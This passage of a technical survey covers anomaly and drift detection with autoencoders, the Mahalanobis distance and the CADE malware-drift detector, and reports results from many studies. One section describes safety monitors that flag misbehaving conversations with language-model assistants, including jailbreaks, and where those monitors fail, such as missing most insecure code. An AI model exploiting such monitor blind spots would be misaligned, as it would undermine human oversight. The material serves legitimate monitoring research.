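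Bouman and Heskes report that the failure was not easy to find in every case, and that it depended on the digits chosen as normal and on the random seed, the number that fixes a network's starting weights. In some runs, a low-error region vanished after one pass through the training data and returned after the next. Another low-error region, in the network for 0s and 1s, contained slanted 1s, which are unusual but normal. They regard the inconsistency as part of the danger, since an operator with only normal data has no accurate way to judge whether a particular network will fail later.

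### How often real anomalies slip through

Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, rebuilt the autoencoder for the digits 4, 5 and 7 and tested it on the other seven. Its average AUC was a respectable 0.866, but results differed greatly between digits.

In a further test, Bouman and Heskes gave the network a nine-dimensional latent space and placed a second autoencoder inside it. They measured the error in the final image and how much the second autoencoder changed the latent representation. Together, the thresholds for these two scores flagged about 5% of normal images.

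| Foreign digit | Flagged by image error | Flagged by latent error | Flagged by neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.5% | 44.4% | 2.4% |
| 0 | 95.2% | 32.5% | 4.2% |
| 8 | 87.6% | 12.4% | 11.7% |
| 3 | 82.7% | 12.9% | 16.5% |
| 6 | 58.1% | 38.8% | 36.4% |
| 1 | 12.3% | 57.6% | 39.6% |
| 9 | 10.1% | 4.9% | 87.0% |

Image reconstruction error missed nearly nine in ten of the 1s and 9s. The latent score recovered about half of the 1s but hardly any of the 9s. These were ordinary handwritten digits, not adversarial examples.

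In an earlier experiment, Yoon, Noh and Park (2021), in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, left out one MNIST digit at a time and trained on the other nine. A plain autoencoder averaged an AUC of 0.677 at detecting the left-out digit. For the digit 1, the AUC was 0.131, far worse than guessing, because the unfamiliar 1s usually had lower reconstruction errors than the familiar digits. Yoon and colleagues suggest that an autoencoder can assemble some digits from parts of others. For instance, a 4 laid over a 7 looks like a 9.

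Autoencoders are particularly prone to reconstructing simple anomalies well. When Yoon and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the photographs in CIFAR-10, its AUC for detecting plain grey images was 0.006, meaning that it almost always scored a grey image as more normal than a photograph. Yamaç and colleagues found that a variational autoencoder, which adds randomness to the latent representation, reconstructed strongly blurred photographs more accurately than sharp ones. An autoencoder might also reconstruct an unknown malware family with few active features well and therefore miss it, although none of these experiments used software.

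Better training does not necessarily improve anomaly detection. In *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection*, the CMS Collaboration (2025) trained an autoencoder on simulated particle jets from top quarks, each described by eight features. They then tested whether it could detect jets containing hypothetical dark matter. Detection improved early in training but declined as the network got better at reconstructing the top-quark jets, ending at an AUC close to 0.5.

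### Competing explanations

The simplest explanation is that the network learns to copy its input. *A Unified Model for Multi-class Anomaly Detection* (You, Cui and colleagues, 2022) describes an "identical shortcut" in which a network trained on many classes reconstructs normal and anomalous inputs equally well. In *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective*, Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024) replied that a narrow enough latent layer makes this impossible. They proved that the network can't reproduce every possible input if the latent representation is less than half as long as the layer before it.

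Copying can't fully explain why autoencoders reconstruct some anomalies well. Bouman and Heskes observed this failure with a latent layer of two numbers, and the CMS Collaboration found no improvement when it narrowed its latent layer from six numbers to two. One of the autoencoders that Yoon and colleagues tested rebuilt blank images and letters from foreign alphabets but failed to rebuild a picture of a shirt, so it was not copying whatever it received.

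A second explanation is that very different images share edges, strokes and other low-level features. Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know*, trained one variational autoencoder on pictures of clothing and another on handwritten digits. The two networks' responses to the same images were strongly correlated in the early layers and less so in later ones. The clothing network also reconstructed digits surprisingly well. This explanation is convincing for images, but it can't account for the two-dimensional experiments, where each input is a pair of numbers and has no edges to share.

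Yoon and colleagues trained an autoencoder on eight separate clusters of points and found low errors in the gaps between them. Bouman and Heskes found low errors outside the data as well. Yamaç and colleagues describe both failures geometrically, as what they call join blindness. If one malware family varies only in feature A and another only in feature B, a linear autoencoder that reconstructs both families exactly must also reconstruct every combination of A and B, including apps that belong to neither family. A non-linear network could in principle learn just the two families, but reconstruction training doesn't penalize it for reconstructing the combinations too.

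The same geometry can produce false alarms. Yamaç and colleagues predict that a network with too little capacity keeps what the normal classes have in common and loses what makes each one distinct. *Topological Obstructions to Autoencoding* (2021) describes a related problem caused by the overall shape of the data. If normal inputs form a circle, any continuous encoder with one latent number must give the same value to some pair of opposite points. The decoder then produces the same output for both, so at least one of them has an error of at least the circle's radius.

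### Remedies and their costs

Cai and colleagues recommend shrinking the latent representation until it has room only for normal variation. On one collection of chest X-rays, reducing it from 128 numbers to 4 raised the AUC from 60.5% to 72.9%. On a collection of brain scans, however, the best size was 32, which gave 87.1%, compared with 70.8% for 4. For the digits 4, 5 and 7, Yamaç and colleagues also improved detection by using a larger representation, with nine numbers instead of two. *MedIAnomaly* (2024), a comparison of methods for medical images, notes that researchers still find the best size by looking at test results, which an operator waiting for unknown anomalies can't do.

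Another approach is to restrict what reaches the decoder. In *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly*, Gong, Liu and colleagues (2019) gave the autoencoder a memory of typical latent patterns, 100 of them for MNIST. The network compares each input's latent representation with these patterns and sends the decoder a weighted mixture of the closest ones instead. The reconstruction of an anomaly should then look normal, and so differ from the input by a large error. Because a mixture of many patterns could still reproduce an anomaly, Gong and colleagues set small weights to zero.

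Yoon and colleagues, like Bouman and Heskes, object that the memory may also lack what is needed to rebuild an unusual but normal input. When Cai and colleagues compared this design with a plain autoencoder with 16 latent numbers, it did slightly better on two sets of chest X-rays and worse on two sets of brain scans, scoring 63.9% against 82.6% on one of them.

Yoon and colleagues tackle the missing constraint directly with a normalised autoencoder. They turn the reconstruction error E(x) into a probability:

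p(x) = exp(−E(x)/T) / Ω

T is a scaling constant, and Ω is the total of exp(−E(x)/T) over all possible inputs, which makes the probabilities add up to one. An input can gain probability only if others lose it, so the network can't give every input a low error. Training uses a random search to find inputs that the network currently reconstructs well. Each update lowers the error on real training data and raises it on the inputs from the search. In the experiment with one digit left out, this training method raised the average AUC from 0.677 to 0.955.

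The method depends heavily on the search. When Yoon and colleagues replaced their own search method with two standard ones, they got averages of only 0.679 and 0.682, hardly better than a plain autoencoder. In the CMS Collaboration's first attempt, training kept raising the error on the inputs found by the search until it grew out of control. A modified penalty stopped this, but after long training the network began to reconstruct anomalies again. The penalty still looked normal, and only a test on known anomalies revealed the change.

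Its solution was to train on the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement that would turn the searched inputs into the real ones. This made training stable and detection good without using any anomalies, but calculating the distance took about 90% of the training time and could make training ten times slower. The method also gets harder to apply with more features, and malware classifiers generally use far more than eight.

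A latent density model flags points in sparsely populated parts of the latent space as anomalies. Zong and colleagues proposed a well-known version in 2018 that fits a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to the latent representation and the reconstruction error together. Bouman and Heskes object that anomalies can lie close to normal data in latent space, as (4, 0) does in the example above. In tests by Yoon and colleagues, the model from Zong and colleagues averaged an AUC of 0.423, which is worse than guessing. That result counts against only this way of combining latent density with reconstruction error.

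The most direct follow-up to Bouman and Heskes is Push and Pull, a method from Yamaç and colleagues. They distort a normal input and train the network to return the clean version, as a denoising autoencoder does, with an extra penalty if the output stays too close to the distorted input. Adding this to the autoencoder with nine latent numbers raised its AUC for 4, 5 and 7 from 0.893 to 0.897. Applying it again in the latent space raised the AUC to 0.909, and further adjustments raised it to 0.929. The guarantee covers only the neighbourhoods that the distortions reach, so a new kind of anomaly may fall outside them. For their standard benchmarks, Yamaç and colleagues chose among saved versions of each network using validation data that included anomalies, so those results are optimistic for a monitor that has no anomalies to validate on.

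Bouman concluded in his doctoral thesis, *Rethinking Anomaly Detection* (2025), that anomalies are not guaranteed to be harder to reconstruct than normal data. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning agents, gives a milder warning. It includes an autoencoder among its detectors but cautions against reading the autoencoder's reconstruction error as a probability of abnormality.

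Bouman and Heskes recommend that people who keep using autoencoders search each trained network for artificial inputs with low reconstruction error before relying on it. A grid search is enough for a two-dimensional latent space, and gradient-based optimisation could replace it in larger ones. The search can find anomalies that the network reconstructs well, but it can't prove that there are none. Someone must also decide whether each input it finds is an anomaly or a normal input, such as a slanted 1, which is easy for a picture of a digit but much harder for a list of malware features.

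## The Mahalanobis detector: measuring distance in the classifier's own features

A monitor can use the classifier's own features as its latent space instead of training an autoencoder. These features are the list of numbers that a neural classifier computes from each input before its last layer produces the logits. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) describes a detector that measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training data. It works with an existing classifier and requires neither retraining nor a second network. The distance it uses dates from 1936 and is named after the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis.

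### Centroids and a shared covariance

Write f(x) for the features of input x in the layer before the logits. Lee and colleagues pass the training set through the classifier and compute the centroid μ_c of each class c from these features. They also compute a single covariance matrix for all the classes:

S = (1/N) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − μ_yᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − μ_yᵢ)ᵀ

Here N is the number of training samples and yᵢ is the class of sample i. The diagonal of S holds each feature's variance around the centroids, and the other entries record how pairs of features vary together. The drift score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest centroid:

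D²(x) = min_c (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

The inverse matrix S⁻¹ in effect divides the squared displacement in each direction by the variance in that direction, so even a small displacement adds a lot to the distance in directions where the training data hardly vary.

Suppose a classifier has two features, each with variance 1, and a covariance of 0.8 between them, so they usually rise and fall together. The centroid is (0, 0).

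| Features | Euclidean distance | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2.83 | 8 / 1.8 = 4.4 |
| (2, −2) | 2.83 | 8 / 0.2 = 40 |

Both points have a squared length of 8, so Euclidean distance, which CADE uses, is the same for both. The variance is 1.8 along the diagonal where the features agree and 0.2 along the one where they disagree, so the second point's Mahalanobis score is nine times as high. Checking the features one at a time would not reveal this difference, because in both points each feature is two standard deviations from its mean.

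The argument for this score relies on a link with softmax. If every class's features formed a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud with the same covariance, the correct class probabilities would have exactly the softmax form. Lee and colleagues infer that a softmax classifier's features might be Gaussian, but features that aren't Gaussian can also produce softmax probabilities. As a check, they assigned test images to the nearest centroid and matched the softmax accuracy on three image collections. This confirms that the centroids separate the known classes, but it is weaker evidence about the edges of each cloud, where a monitor has to set its threshold.

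### Two refinements and what they need

Lee and colleagues add two refinements. Before measuring the distance, they shift every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that brings the image closer to its nearest centroid:

x̂ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ D²(x))

This step uses the fast gradient sign method to make the image look more familiar rather than to cause a misclassification. It helps if familiar images move closer to the nearest class mean more easily than foreign ones do.

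The other refinement measures the distance at several layers, each with its own centroids and covariance, and takes a weighted sum of the scores. Earlier layers sometimes detected foreign images better than the last layer did. The weights come from a logistic regression, which needs examples of both normal and abnormal inputs.

Lee and colleagues trained a ResNet, a common image network, on CIFAR-10 and, in one test, ran it on photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, softmax confidence caught 32.5% of the house numbers and the plain Mahalanobis distance caught 54.5%. Shifting the pixels alone raised the Mahalanobis rate to 92.3%, combining layers alone raised it to 91.5%, and doing both raised it to 96.4%. ODIN, a competing method that adds temperature scaling and a similar pixel shift to softmax confidence, caught 86.6%.

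Lee and colleagues obtained only the 54.5% Mahalanobis figure without using examples of anomalies. For the others, they tuned the settings on 1,000 familiar and 1,000 foreign images, taking the foreign images from the same collection they then tested the detector on. Since foreign images may not be available in practice, they repeated the tests with settings tuned on FGSM images instead. The table gives the percentage of foreign images the ResNet monitors caught. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes, and LSUN contains photographs of scenes.

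| Familiar / foreign | Softmax confidence | ODIN, tuned on foreign images | Mahalanobis, tuned on foreign images | Mahalanobis, tuned on FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 32.5 | 86.6 | 96.4 | 75.8 |
| CIFAR-10 / LSUN | 45.4 | 73.8 | 98.9 | 98.1 |
| CIFAR-100 / SVHN | 20.3 | 62.7 | 91.9 | 41.9 |
| CIFAR-100 / LSUN | 18.8 | 45.6 | 90.9 | 56.6 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 78.3 | 79.8 | 98.4 | 94.1 |

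Even without foreign images to tune on, the detector beat softmax confidence in all 18 combinations of network and data. Lee and colleagues also say it outperformed an ODIN tuned on foreign images, but it did not in the first and third rows of their results.

Once drift has been found, an operator can add a new class without retraining by averaging the features of its samples and updating the covariance. Lee and colleagues started with half the classes of CIFAR-100 and added the rest this way. On a measure that balances accuracy on old and new classes, their method scored 40.0%, against 32.7% for a softmax classifier whose last layer they kept updating.

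### Results on adversarial images

Lee and colleagues generated adversarial images with FGSM, its iterative version, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack. The strongest baseline was local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which uses the distances from an input to its nearest neighbours to estimate the number of directions in which the nearby data vary. Each detector learned its layer weights from attacked versions of a tenth of the test images. The table gives AUC (%) for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10.

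| Attack | LID, same attack in training | Mahalanobis, same attack in training | LID, only FGSM in training | Mahalanobis, only FGSM in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative | 96.3 | 99.6 | 95.4 | 98.9 |
| DeepFool | 88.5 | 91.6 | 71.9 | 78.1 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 82.2 | 95.8 | 77.5 | 93.9 |

When trained only on FGSM examples, the detector still worked well against two of the other attacks but less well against DeepFool, where its AUC fell from 95.7% to 72.2% for a ResNet trained on SVHN. All these figures depended on adversarial examples of some kind, whereas MagNet trained on none. The attacks targeted only the classifier, so the figures don't cover an adaptive attacker.

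### Feature length and Mahalanobis++

Later tests on larger networks gave inconsistent results. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) compared two strong ImageNet classifiers on a cleaned collection of foreign images. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the Mahalanobis distance missed 31.3% of the foreign ones with the first classifier and 58.2% with the second, even though the second was the more accurate classifier.

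They traced the problem to the length of the feature vectors. If the features formed Gaussian clouds with a shared covariance, lengths within a class would hardly vary. In the second network they varied widely, within and between classes. Inputs with longer feature vectors got higher scores, whether or not they were familiar. This also explains why the detector often accepts plain single-colour images, which produce weak activations and therefore short vectors.

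The remedy is to divide each feature vector by its length before computing the centroids, the covariance and the distance. Across 44 ImageNet models and five out-of-distribution datasets, this reduced the average share of out-of-distribution images the detector missed from 42.5% to 34.9%, and it helped 41 of the models. For two of the three exceptions, the feature lengths were already well behaved. The largest gain was for a ResNet trained with a supervised contrastive loss, where misses fell from 95.5% to 44.5%. In tests on 17 kinds of simple synthetic image, one model failed 14 before the change and none after it.

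Dividing a feature vector by its length also discards the length, so the detector can't catch an anomaly that differs only in that respect. For example, the toy pairs (4, 4) and (40, 40) from earlier both become (0.71, 0.71). The results suggest that this rarely matters for ImageNet classifiers, but it may matter for other data. Even after the correction, the detector missed more than a third of foreign images on average.

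### What a classifier's features leave out

No choice of distance can recover information that the features lack. Li and colleagues trained a network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart, then tested whether the Mahalanobis distance could detect dogs. It reached an AUC of 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the dogs' features fell among those of the cats.

To measure how much information was missing from the features, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and foreign images, which no real monitor could do. Even this oracle could not cleanly separate ImageNet from the hardest foreign collection. Where the information was present, the Mahalanobis distance often obscured it by including irrelevant directions. Keeping only the best set of principal components raised the detector's AUC by more than 10 points on average, but finding that set required the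 foreign images, and the best set for one foreign collection made detection of others worse.

Using the covariance can make detection worse. In the experiment described earlier, Li and colleagues gradually replaced S with the identity matrix, which turns the Mahalanobis distance into the Euclidean one, and detection improved even though the model fit the training data less well. S⁻¹ gives the most weight to the directions in which the training data vary least, and foreign inputs may not stand out in those directions. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports a similar effect on a different set of tests. But in 2018 Lee and colleagues found that Mahalanobis distance clearly outperformed Euclidean distance for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. Neither distance is therefore a safe default, and CADE's use of the Euclidean one is not obviously a weakness.

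Longer training can make the loss of information worse. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) describes the extreme case, known as neural collapse, in which all training samples of a class end up with the same features. The centroids of ten classes then span only nine dimensions, so in a layer with 512 features, the training data do not vary in the other 503 directions. This is ideal for classification, but the network has discarded the differences that would mark an input as foreign.

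### The same distance on language-model activations

In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model, a classifier that labels conversations with an AI assistant as safe or unsafe. They fitted one Gaussian to its last-layer activations on safe training conversations, then added each new conversation's Mahalanobis distance from that Gaussian to the guard's own score. They tested this on seven kinds of misbehaviour absent from the training data, with thresholds set for 1% false alarms on familiar safe conversations. For a guard with 9 billion parameters, adding the distance raised average recall from 38.8% to 44.8%. Recall rose from 46.3% to 64.7% on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, but only from zero to 1.8% on insecure code.

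The monitor also flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili, none of which the guard alone had flagged. Adding 20 Swahili examples to the data used to fit the Gaussian reduced this to 7.6% without lowering average recall. The fix is easy, but someone must first notice the false alarms and recognise what they have in common. Feng and colleagues also found that the activations for familiar conversations lay mostly along a single line from safe to unsafe. Some of the new misbehaviour fell on the same line, and the distance was less useful for detecting it.

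Other work changes how the distance is applied. *AP-OOD* (2026) points out that averaging over all the words in a text can hide an anomaly, because two very different sequences may have the same mean. *VLA-FAIL* (2026), which monitors robot-control models, measures the distance at each position in the sequence and keeps the largest. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) compared distances on language-model features and found that Mahalanobis performed worse than two simpler distances on all but one of the larger models.

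### The trade-off with an autoencoder

An autoencoder loses different information. To rebuild its input, it has to keep whatever contributes most to the squared error, such as the background and lighting of a photograph, even if this doesn't help tell the classes apart. It can lose a small detail that distinguishes one class from another, because leaving it out adds little to the error.

Classifiers trained on one narrow kind of data show one side of the trade-off. In a collection made up entirely of X-rays, knowing that an image is an X-ray doesn't help identify the disease. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, proved that a classifier which compresses its input as far as its task allows will discard such information. Real networks compress less completely, so the team ran tests on 11 narrow collections, including tissue slides, satellite images and diseased leaves,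 leaving a third of the classes out of training. The table shows the average percentage of foreign images missed when the threshold accepted 95% of familiar ones. The averages exclude one atypical collection.

| Features and score | Unseen classes of the same kind | Unrelated images |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, softmax confidence | 61.8 | 38.9 |
| Classifier, Mahalanobis distance | 59.9 | 16.2 |
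| General-purpose network, nearest neighbours | 79.7 | 0.9 |

The general-purpose network was trained on varied images but not on the narrow collection. It detected almost every unrelated image but missed four in five images from unseen classes. The classifier's features did better on those classes but missed some images that should have been easy to detect. With a classifier for colon tissue, the Mahalanobis distance missed 27.7% of handwritten digits.

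Methods that reconstruct images fail in the same cases as the general-purpose network. In *Can We Ignore Labels In Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) held back a quarter of the classes in collections of facial expressions, car models and dishes. They tested a diffusion model that fills in hidden parts of an image and scores the mismatch with the original. Its AUC was 55.3%, 51.6% and 52.5% on the three collections, against 70.8%, 69.2% and 78.8% for the softmax confidence of a classifier trained with labels. A model can learn to reconstruct faces well without learning which expressions it has seen before. A new malware family is probably more like an unseen expression than a digit among tissue slides, because it shares much of its structure with known families. This is a reason to use labels when training a monitor for new-class drift.

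Using two sets of features can reduce the trade-off. Yang, Kar and colleagues first rejected images whose features in the general-purpose network were unusual, then applied a second score to the classifier's features. Misses among unrelated images fell from 16.2% to 11.8% with the Mahalanobis distance as the second score, and from 25.8% to 2.5% with a nearest-neighbour score. Misses among unseen classes hardly changed in either case.

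### Adding latent distance to reconstruction error

The Mahalanobis distance can also be used inside an autoencoder. Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, noticed the failure that Bouman and Heskes later proved for linear models. An autoencoder trained on handwritten 0s rebuilt some other digits with less error than about half of the real 0s. They suspected the same cause, that these digits lay near the learned surface but far from the training data. Their score therefore adds the two measurements:

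score(x) = D(z)/s_D + E(x)/s_E

D(z) is the Mahalanobis distance of the latent representation z from the mean of the training representations, and E(x) is the reconstruction error. Dividing each by its standard deviation on held-out normal images, s_D or s_E, keeps either from dominating the combined score. Unlike the layer weights of Lee and colleagues, the weights 1/s_D and 1/s_E can be set without examples of anomalies.

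Denouden and colleagues trained autoencoders on one MNIST digit at a time and treated the other nine as foreign. For each digit they used the latent size that worked best for reconstruction error, the older method, so the comparison favours it. The table shows the percentage of foreign digits missed when the threshold accepted 95% of normal ones.

| Normal digit | Reconstruction error | Combined score |
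|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.8 | 62.5 |
| 3 | 72.3 | 41.3 |
| 9 | 50.6 | 26.3 |
| 7 | 39.3 | 20.9 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 27.2 | 65.6 |

The combined score did better for every digit except 1, where there was almost nothing to improve, and 5, where it more than doubled the misses. The autoencoder for 5 had only two latent dimensions, so many other digits may have landed near the centre. There, the distance term lowers the total score and can hide a large reconstruction error. Raising an alarm when either score is high would avoid this problem but cause more false alarms.

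The combined score also worked across a wider range of latent sizes. When the normal digit was 2 and the autoencoder used 16 latent numbers, reconstruction error missed every foreign digit and the combined score missed 26.3%. With 512 latent numbers, both failed almost completely. Each of these autoencoders had a single normal class, so it needed only one mean. Denouden and colleagues left the case of several normal classes to future work, but any monitor for a malware classifier has to handle it.

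## How CADE detects and explains a drifting sample

CADE has a detector, which checks whether a new sample lies outside every known class, and an explanation module, which identifies the features that put it there. Both use distances in the latent space of a single autoencoder. CADE handles several normal classes by giving each one its own centroid and measure of spread. Yang and colleagues designed it to use the classifier's training data and labels but not the classifier itself, so an operator can add it without retraining the classifier.

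### The training objective

The Android samples in the CADE experiments have 1,340 features each, most of them zero. With so many dimensions, distances between raw samples become less informative, and a drifting sample could lie almost anywhere outside the training data. Yang and colleagues therefore train an encoder so that the Euclidean distance between two samples' encodings reflects whether they belong to the same class.

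Write f(x) for the latent representation of an input x, and x̂ for its reconstruction. Training minimises

E‖x − x̂‖² + λ · E[(1 − y) · d² + y · max(0, m − d)²]

The first term is the usual reconstruction error, averaged over training samples. The second is the contrastive loss, averaged over pairs of samples. In each pair, d is the distance between the two latent representations, and y is 0 if the samples share a class and 1 if they don't. The margin m sets how far apart different classes should be, and λ sets the weight of the contrastive loss. Yang and colleagues used m = 10 and λ = 0.1.

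| Pair | Latent distance | Contrastive cost | Cost after multiplying by λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same class | 2 | 2² = 4 | 0.4 |
| Different classes | 4 | (10 − 4)² = 36 | 3.6 |
| Different classes | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The loss penalizes same-class pairs at any distance above zero, but different-class pairs only when they are less than 10 apart. Without that limit, the network could keep lowering the loss by pushing apart classes that it already separates well. The penalty on different-class pairs is also necessary, because without it the encoder could reduce the loss to zero by mapping every input to the same point. With the penalty, that mapping adds 100 to the loss for every different-class pair.

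The encoder for Android malware reduces 1,340 features to 7 latent dimensions through layers of 512, 128 and 32 units. The encoder for network traffic reduces 83 features to 3 dimensions. In both cases, the number of latent dimensions equals the number of training classes.

### What the labels and the decoder contribute

Yang and colleagues tested what the labels add by running the same detector on an autoencoder with the same layers but no contrastive loss. At the usual threshold, the detector's precision and recall were both zero. They had to lower the threshold to zero, which flags practically every sample, so only the ranking could separate drifting samples from normal ones.

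A classifier also learns from labels, but it only has to put each sample on the correct side of a boundary, so samples of the same class can be widely scattered. The contrastive loss also pulls them close together, which leaves a lot of empty space between classes. Ideally, a new family will fall in that space, but the loss doesn't guarantee this because every training pair comes from known classes. An unknown family can still overlap a known one, as the dogs did with the cats in the experiment by Li and colleagues.

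The reconstruction term should make that less likely. An encoder trained on the contrastive loss alone could, like a classifier, discard whatever doesn't help to separate the known classes, but the decoder needs some of those details to rebuild the input. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) describe the term's purpose in much the same way in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*. The term also works partly against the contrastive loss. That loss is lowest when all samples of a class are encoded as the same point, but the decoder can't rebuild two different samples from the same seven numbers.

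The benefit of the reconstruction term is uncertain. The comparison with a plain autoencoder removes the contrastive loss but keeps the decoder, so it doesn't isolate the term's effect, and seven numbers can't preserve much of 1,340 features. Some evidence of novelty is lost before encoding, because Yang and colleagues build the feature list from the training data. A permission that no training app requests is not on it. They also drop features with a variance below 0.003, which removes any present-or-absent feature found in fewer than about 0.3% of the training apps. The missing features may well include a new family's most distinctive ones.

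In CADE's printed loss formula, the reconstruction term sums the squared differences over all features, but the text calls it a mean squared error. Averaging over features would make the term 1,340 times smaller for the Android data, so the same λ would give the contrastive loss far more influence. Anyone who reimplements CADE from the formula needs to know which version they are using.

CADE's performance can depend heavily on λ and m. On the network traffic, Yang and colleagues tried λ at 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 and got average F1 scores of 0.94, 0.96, 0.67 and 0.95. Each average covers three tests, with a different attack left out of training in each. The 0.67 average has a standard deviation of 0.47, as happens when CADE detects two of the attacks almost perfectly and misses the other completely. Yang and colleagues conclude that too small a λ hurts performance, which fits the Android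 results, where F1 was lowest at 0.001, but not the network results. Scores on the network traffic also varied erratically with m, at 0.72, 0.96, 0.77 and 0.98 for margins of 5, 10, 15 and 20. An operator without examples of future attacks can't tell in advance which settings will fail.

### Scoring a new sample

Once training is over, CADE uses only the encoder. The detection algorithm has five steps:

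1. Encode all the training samples and average the latent representations in each class i to get its centroid cᵢ.
2. Measure the distance from each training sample to the centroid of its class, and take the median of these distances, d̃ᵢ.
3. Compute the class's median absolute deviation, MADᵢ = b · median(|d − d̃ᵢ|), where d runs over the distances from step 2 and b is a constant.
4. Encode the new sample, measure its distance dᵢ to every centroid, and compute a score for each class, Aᵢ = |dᵢ − d̃ᵢ| / MADᵢ.
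5. Keep the lowest of these scores and flag the sample if it is above 3.5.

CADE keeps the lowest score, so a sample passes if it fits any one class. Dividing by the MAD gives each class its own limit, so a family with many variants can spread out more than a uniform one before CADE flags its samples.

CADE does not use reconstruction error in any of these steps, so it can miss anomalies like the point (4, 0) in the earlier toy example.

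Yang and colleagues measure the distance to a centroid instead of to the nearest training sample because a single odd training sample could otherwise make everything near it look normal. Using centroids also takes less computation. *Combating Concept Drift with Explanatory Detection and Adaptation for Android Malware Classification* (2024) notes that CADE can score a sample without going through the entire training set. But one centroid describes a family poorly if the family consists of several separate groups.

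Suppose a class has five training samples, at distances of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4 from its centroid. The median distance is 1.0. The distances differ from it by 0.2, 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.4, and the median of these differences is 0.1. Multiplying this by b = 1.4826 gives a MAD of about 0.148.

| New sample's distance | Calculation | Score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.3 / 0.148 | 2.0 | No |
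| 1.6 | 0.6 / 0.148 | 4.05 | Yes |
| 0.3 | 0.7 / 0.148 | 4.7 | Yes |

The last row, like the others, is for a sample assumed to be an outlier for every other class too. It shows an odd consequence of the absolute value in step 4, which the subsection after next covers.

### Where 1.4826 and 3.5 come from

The MAD is useful because a few extreme values barely affect it. If the fifth training distance were 14 instead of 1.4, the median would still be 1.0 and the MAD still 0.148, so CADE would still flag anything beyond about 1.52. But the standard deviation would grow to 5.8, and a rule that set the limit at 3.5 standard deviations above the mean would flag only distances beyond about 24, missing even the sample at 14. *Automatic Anomaly Detection in the Cloud Via Statistical Learning* (2017) notes that the median tolerates anomalies in up to half of the data, whereas a single anomaly can distort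 the mean. CADE is only partly protected, because its centroids are means. If one sample in a hundred lies 10 units from the mean of the others, it shifts the centroid by 0.1.

For normally distributed values, 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation (MAD) equals the standard deviation, so a score of 3.5 means 3.5 standard deviations from the median. Yang and colleagues describe both numbers as widely used empirical values. The documentation of netneurotools, a neuroscience software library, uses the same 3.5 cut-off and cites a 1993 handbook on outliers by Boris Iglewicz and David Hoaglin as its source.

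If a class's distances were normally distributed, about one sample in 2,000 would score above 3.5. Real distances may have longer tails. In tests on battery data, *An Open-Access Benchmark of Statistical and Machine-Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025) found that a scaling factor of 1.4826 produced more false positives than one calculated from a percentile. CADE uses the same factor, b, for every class, so changing b has the same effect as changing the threshold. With the usual b of 1.4826 and threshold of 3.5, CADE flags a sample when it is more than 5.19 unscaled MADs from the median distance of every class. The program Yang and colleagues released lets users set the margin, λ, the proportion of same-class pairs and the threshold, but not b.

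A more serious problem is that CADE computes the centroids and MADs from the samples it trained on. Training has pulled those samples together, so the limits may be too tight for new ones, as with thresholds based on training reconstruction errors. Held-out samples would avoid this, although small families might have too few to spare. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the median is noisy for small classes and expect the contrastive loss to help by making each class compact. But a very compact class has a very small MAD, so slight changes in a known family produce high scores. If more than half of a class's training samples lie at exactly the same distance from the centroid, the MAD is zero and the score is undefined.

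### Samples too close to the centroid

In the worked example, a sample at distance 0.3 is closer to the centroid than any training sample, yet it gets a higher score than one at 1.6. A sample at the centroid would score 6.7. The CADE paper describes a test for whether a distance is "large enough", but its formula also flags unusually small distances. The conference slides by Yang and colleagues give the same two-sided rule, flagging anything outside the median plus or minus a multiple of the MAD. PyPI's *CADE-FIRCE*, an unofficial 2026 repackaging of the code, also compares the lowest score over the classes with the threshold.

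How often CADE flags a sample for being too close to its class centroid depends on the number of latent dimensions. Suppose a class follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. In three dimensions, the lower limit on distance falls below zero, so no sample can be too close. In seven, the limit is about 0.1, so CADE flags only samples almost exactly at the centroid. In 128, nearly all samples lie between 9 and 13 units from the centroid, and CADE would flag anything closer than about 8.8. The absolute value is probably harmless for the two encoders in the original experiments if the classes are roughly round, but it could cause unexpected flags in larger latent spaces.

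The two-sided rule can also help when a family has two variants that form separate groups on either side of the centroid, with nothing in between. A sample at the centroid belongs to neither group, but a limit on large distances alone would accept it. CADE would flag it if the two groups were tight enough.

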